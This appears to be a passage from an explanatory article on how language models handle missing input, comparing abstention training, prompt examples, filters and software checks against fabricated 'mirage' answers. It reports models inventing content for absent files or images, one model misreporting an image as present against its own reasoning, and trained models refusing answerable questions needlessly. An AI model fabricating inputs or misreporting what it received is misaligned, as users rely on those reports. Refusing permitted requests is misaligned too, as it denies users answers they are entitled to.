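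Suppose a question has probability u of being unanswerable, and a guess has probability p of being right if it is answerable. If the model can always identify a real gap, a guess earns (1 − u)p on average and an abstention earns u − (1 − u). Abstaining is then better when

u > (1 − u)(1 + p)

When p is 0.5, the model should abstain only if u is above 0.6. Without the penalty for needless abstention, the condition becomes u > (1 − u)p, and the threshold drops to one third. As expected from the lower threshold, removing the penalty made the model much more cautious.

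| | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: gap identified | Answerable: declined | Answerable: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Original model, five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Trained without the penalty | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Trained with the penalty (Abstain-R1) | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

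Liang and colleagues describe the increase in needless refusals as modest because the original model already declined 18.8% of the answerable questions. But the harm to this model from learning to abstain looks large compared with the bottom row, where training without unanswerable questions almost eliminated needless refusals and produced 10 points more correct answers.

Five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, had much of the same effect without any training. But they didn't help every model. A version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights declined no more unanswerable questions with the examples than without them.

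When a necessary fact is missing, a model can do better than refuse. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, the researchers removed or altered a necessary fact in about 30% of the training problems. The model gets 1 point for asking for the missing fact, 0.6 for giving an answer that depends on it, and 0.3 for abstaining. It loses 0.3 points for stating an assumption and then answering, and 1 point for silently inventing the fact.

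In Qwen3-8B, the new reward reduced accuracy less than training the model only to refuse. Accuracy on GSM8K was 93.9% after ordinary training on complete problems, 91.5% with the new reward, and 88.0% after refusal training with "I don't know". On the wider LiveBench tests, the average stayed at 59.0, while on SciBench, a set of science problems, it was 53.7 instead of 56.0. Accuracy measures needless refusals only indirectly, since wrong answers lower it too. On incomplete problems, the new method also scored slightly higher than refusal training, but that benchmark ranks responses in the same order as the training reward, which gives the new method an advantage.

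### Does the training carry over?

The records of successive models suggest that training on one kind of missing input may not help with another. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports a controlled test of this. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions with the right picture and varied what else the training data contained. When the picture was black or wrong, the correct response was to decline. The last row is a control in which every picture was right but some questions were unanswerable.

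| Added to the training data | Mirages, black picture | Mirages, wrong picture from same field | Mirages, picture from another field | Declined with right picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No further training) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Black pictures | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Wrong pictures | 22% | 15% | 2% | 26% |
| Black and wrong pictures | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |
| Unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0% |

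Training on black pictures eliminated mirages for black pictures, but the model still answered almost every question when given a wrong picture. General practice at declining unanswerable questions didn't help either, and a model trained this way can still describe a picture that isn't there.

The training did carry over between subjects. When the researchers left all material from one field, such as chest X-rays, out of the training, the model still produced fewer mirages in that field than before. Developers may therefore need examples of each way input can go missing, but not examples from every subject.

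The researchers ran their full method on this model four times, changing only the random seed. Needless refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most refusals.

### How many warnings are false

Even a low rate of false warnings can make many of a model's warnings wrong, because most requests are complete. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests lack some input. If the model flags 95% of these and 1% of the complete requests, it gives 19 correct warnings and about 10 false ones.

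- Incomplete requests: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, of which the model flags 19
- Complete requests: 980, of which the model flags 980 × 0.01 = 9.8
- Share of warnings that are false: 9.8 / (19 + 9.8) = 34%

About one warning in three is false, although the model is right about 99% of the complete requests. The share depends heavily on both rates:

| Requests with missing input | Complete requests flagged | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share false |
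|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 2% | 1% | 19 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 2 | 10 | 84% |
| 2% | 15% | 19 | 147 | 89% |

The bottom row uses roughly the average rate of needless refusals from the four training runs on images. At that rate, a model that would otherwise have fabricated every time avoids 19 fabrications but gives 147 needless warnings. That is worthwhile only if a fabrication is nearly eight times as bad as a needless warning, which could easily be true for a missing brain scan but probably not for a birthday message.

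The harm from a false warning also depends on what the model does next. If it answers anyway, a user whose request was complete only has to read an extra sentence, but if it refuses, the user has to ask again. In either case, people learn to ignore the warnings if they are often false.

Developers can shift the balance between answering and reporting missing input, both during training and afterwards. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, making half of the training problems incomplete improved the handling of missing facts but lowered scores on ordinary problems, and making 10% incomplete had the opposite effect. When the researchers lowered the probability of the token that begins a refusal in one of the finished image models, needless refusals fell from 29% to 10%, but mirages rose from 6% to 10%.

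### Checking the input in software

Software can avoid much of this trade-off because it can check whether a file arrived rather than infer it from the prompt. If an upload failed, the program can report the failure to the user without calling the model.

A case from *TrustDABench* (2026), a test of data analysis, shows why it is risky to rely on the model to report missing input. The task was to compare two lists of personnel, but the researchers had removed one of the files. Qwen3.6-27B's reasoning mentioned that only one file was there, but the model then treated the missing list as empty and reported that the lists had no entries in common. An invented zero is especially misleading because it looks like the result of a comparison. A program that checked for both files would have stopped the task before the model produced a number.

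The check is harder when the user forgets the attachment, because no upload has failed and the program has to recognise from the wording that the user meant to include something. Searching for phrases such as "the attached report" would catch many cases, but it would also flag a request to write an email that contains such a phrase.

A gentler option is to tell the model what arrived. Asadi and colleagues found that the false line "Number of attachments: 1" made models invent pictures more often, so a truthful "Number of attachments: 0" might make them do so less often, though this seems to be untested. Neither measure would help with the manual that lost its pressure limit during conversion, because the file did arrive. The software would have to compare the converted text with the original, for example by checking that it contains every footnote and text box.

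A model filling in a form with an enforced format such as OpenAI's can't omit a required field, so developers should add a value such as "insufficient evidence" to every list of options and let text fields be empty. This takes almost no effort, but it only works if the model uses the option. GPT-5.5 did so reliably, while many of the open models hardly ever did.

A model shouldn't be asked to report facts that the software can check. In Vohra's study of missing scans, Claude sometimes recorded an image as present after writing in its reasoning that there was none. The software could fill in that field itself and reject any diagnosis when no image is attached.

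**Answering with and without the input.** Comparing a model's answer with the one it gives when the input is withheld can provide some evidence of whether it used the input, which a file check can't do. In *MARCUS*, the companion study to *Mirage*, O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues (2026) built this comparison into a system for interpreting heart tracings, ultrasound videos and MRI scans. Three specialised models each handle one type of input, and a coordinating program sends them questions and checks their answers.

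According to the code's documentation, AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), the program rewords each question three times and compares the answers, then asks the question again without the image. If the model gives a similar answer just as confidently, the program marks the answer as a possible mirage. It bases its confidence on how well the answers to the rewordings agree and how much difference the image makes, and refuses or adds a warning when that confidence is low.

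The whole system had a mirage rate of 0%, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think. Asadi and colleagues report that the specialised models produced mirages when used alone, at rates comparable to those of leading models, and that the check eliminated these without reducing diagnostic accuracy.

The rewordings matter because inventions vary. If a model without an image names one of three diagnoses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two separate inventions agree with probability

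0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

A single comparison would miss a mirage in 62% of cases, because the mirage would differ from the answer given without the image. Three rewordings would all agree only 16% of the time, so comparing them would usually reveal the mirage.

The comparison could also lead the program to reject correct answers, most often for healthy patients. When a patient's heart tracing is normal and "normal" is also the model's default guess, a correct reading looks the same as one that ignored the tracing. The documentation doesn't report how often this happens. The check also needs at least four calls to the model for each question instead of one.

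A check that doesn't require retraining the model uses a separate model to score how well a picture matches a question and blocks poor matches. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports that putting one such model, SigLIP, in front of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered the mirage rate to 6%. One of the paper's trained versions had the same mirage rate and slightly more needless refusals, but it correctly answered 45% of the questions shown with the right picture, compared with 38% for the original with the filter. Most of the other models tested produced more mirages to begin with. For these, training usually reduced mirages more than the filter did at the same rate of needless refusals, because a filter doesn't prevent mirages on pictures it lets through.
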